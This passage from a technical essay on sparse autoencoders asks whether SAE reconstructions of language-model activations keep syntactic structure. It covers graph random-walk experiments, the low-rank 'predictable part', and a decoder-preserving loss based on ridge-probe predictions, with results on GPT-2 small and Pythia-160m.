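
Another experiment by Lubana and colleagues is closer to the geometry of a syntax tree. They placed words such as "apple" and "car" at the nodes of a small graph and gave Gemma 2 2B a random walk of 500 tokens along its edges. After enough steps, two-dimensional projections of the model's activations resemble the graph, although the model can't have seen that graph in training. The predictable part reproduced this arrangement clearly, while ordinary SAE codes did so only partially. When they replaced the final token's projection with that of another node, the model's predictions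 changed as expected for four of nine nodes with the predictable part and for none with the other codes. This suggests that sparse codes can obscure distances that depend on context, as distances in a syntax tree do. A structural probe on each code and on x̂ would test whether they obscure syntactic distances too.

*Priors in Time* also reports that the predictable part is nearly low-rank, since restricting the dimensions of its attention layer hardly affected reconstruction. This is consistent with the small bottleneck that worked for Deng and colleagues. The *Priors in Time* method worked best near the middle of the models. In a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated.

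### Equal error, different readouts

FVU alone can't show whether an SAE has kept syntax, and knowing L0 as well doesn't settle it. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this for probes fitted with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row, n the number of rows and ρ the strength of the penalty. If y lists the labels to predict, the probe's predictions are K_X y, where

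K_X = X(XᵀX + nρI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Refitting the probe on the reconstructions gives a second matrix, K_X̂. The squared length of K_X y − K_X̂ y measures how much the reconstruction changes the predictions for the label y. Deshpande constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error, the same L0 and the same average change over all possible labels. The first changes the predictions for one label but not another, and the second does the reverse. If one label were grammatical number and the other were topic, we couldn't tell from the usual scores which of the two an SAE had kept.

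A decoder-preserving SAE adds this change in predictions to its training loss. To see why that could help weak signals, consider the simpler problem of keeping only a few directions of X. Leaving out a direction with total squared size s costs s under the ordinary loss, but only

(s / (s + nρ))²

under the new term. With nρ = 1, directions of size 100 and 1 have costs of 0.98 and 0.25. The weaker direction now costs about a quarter as much to omit as the stronger one, instead of a hundredth. It still costs less, however, so in this simplified problem the new term alone never saves a weak direction in preference to a strong one. Giving some labels more weight can change the order. Here, labels that depend on the weaker direction would need about four times the weight of the others.

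In experiments on artificial data, Deshpande gave extra weight to a chosen set of weak signals. The median change in predictions for new combinations of those signals fell by 25%, and reconstruction did not get measurably worse. A syntactic version could use the coordinates of Bx as labels, where B is a structural probe's matrix. If an SAE trained this way preserved the syntax tree at the same L0 and nearly the same FVU, any loss of syntax in an ordinary SAE wouldn't be forced by a shortage of slots. If the FVU rose sharply, that would support the slot argument.

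The main language-model experiment weighted all labels equally and included no grammatical ones. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and an average of 32 active per token. One SAE in each pair used the ordinary loss, and the other also used the additional term. The SAEs with the additional term reduced the change in predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%, while their reconstruction error was the same or very slightly lower. About two-thirds of randomly chosen labels clearly benefited, but about 9% did clearly worse. An average gain therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular label, such as subjecthood, benefits.

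The model also may not be able to use information that a refitted probe can read from a reconstruction. When the new reconstructions replaced its activations, GPT-2 small's predictions on web text stayed slightly closer to normal than with the ordinary reconstructions. But its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on sentences where it had to identify who receives an object.

The additional term also did not gather information into fewer latents. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160m, Deshpande trained probes on five latents for 60 groups of concepts. The average AUC was 0.004 lower with the new SAE, a tiny but statistically significant difference. A better-preserved label can still be scattered or absorbed, so an SAE that kept the whole tree in x̂ might have no more recognisable syntactic latents than an ordinary one.
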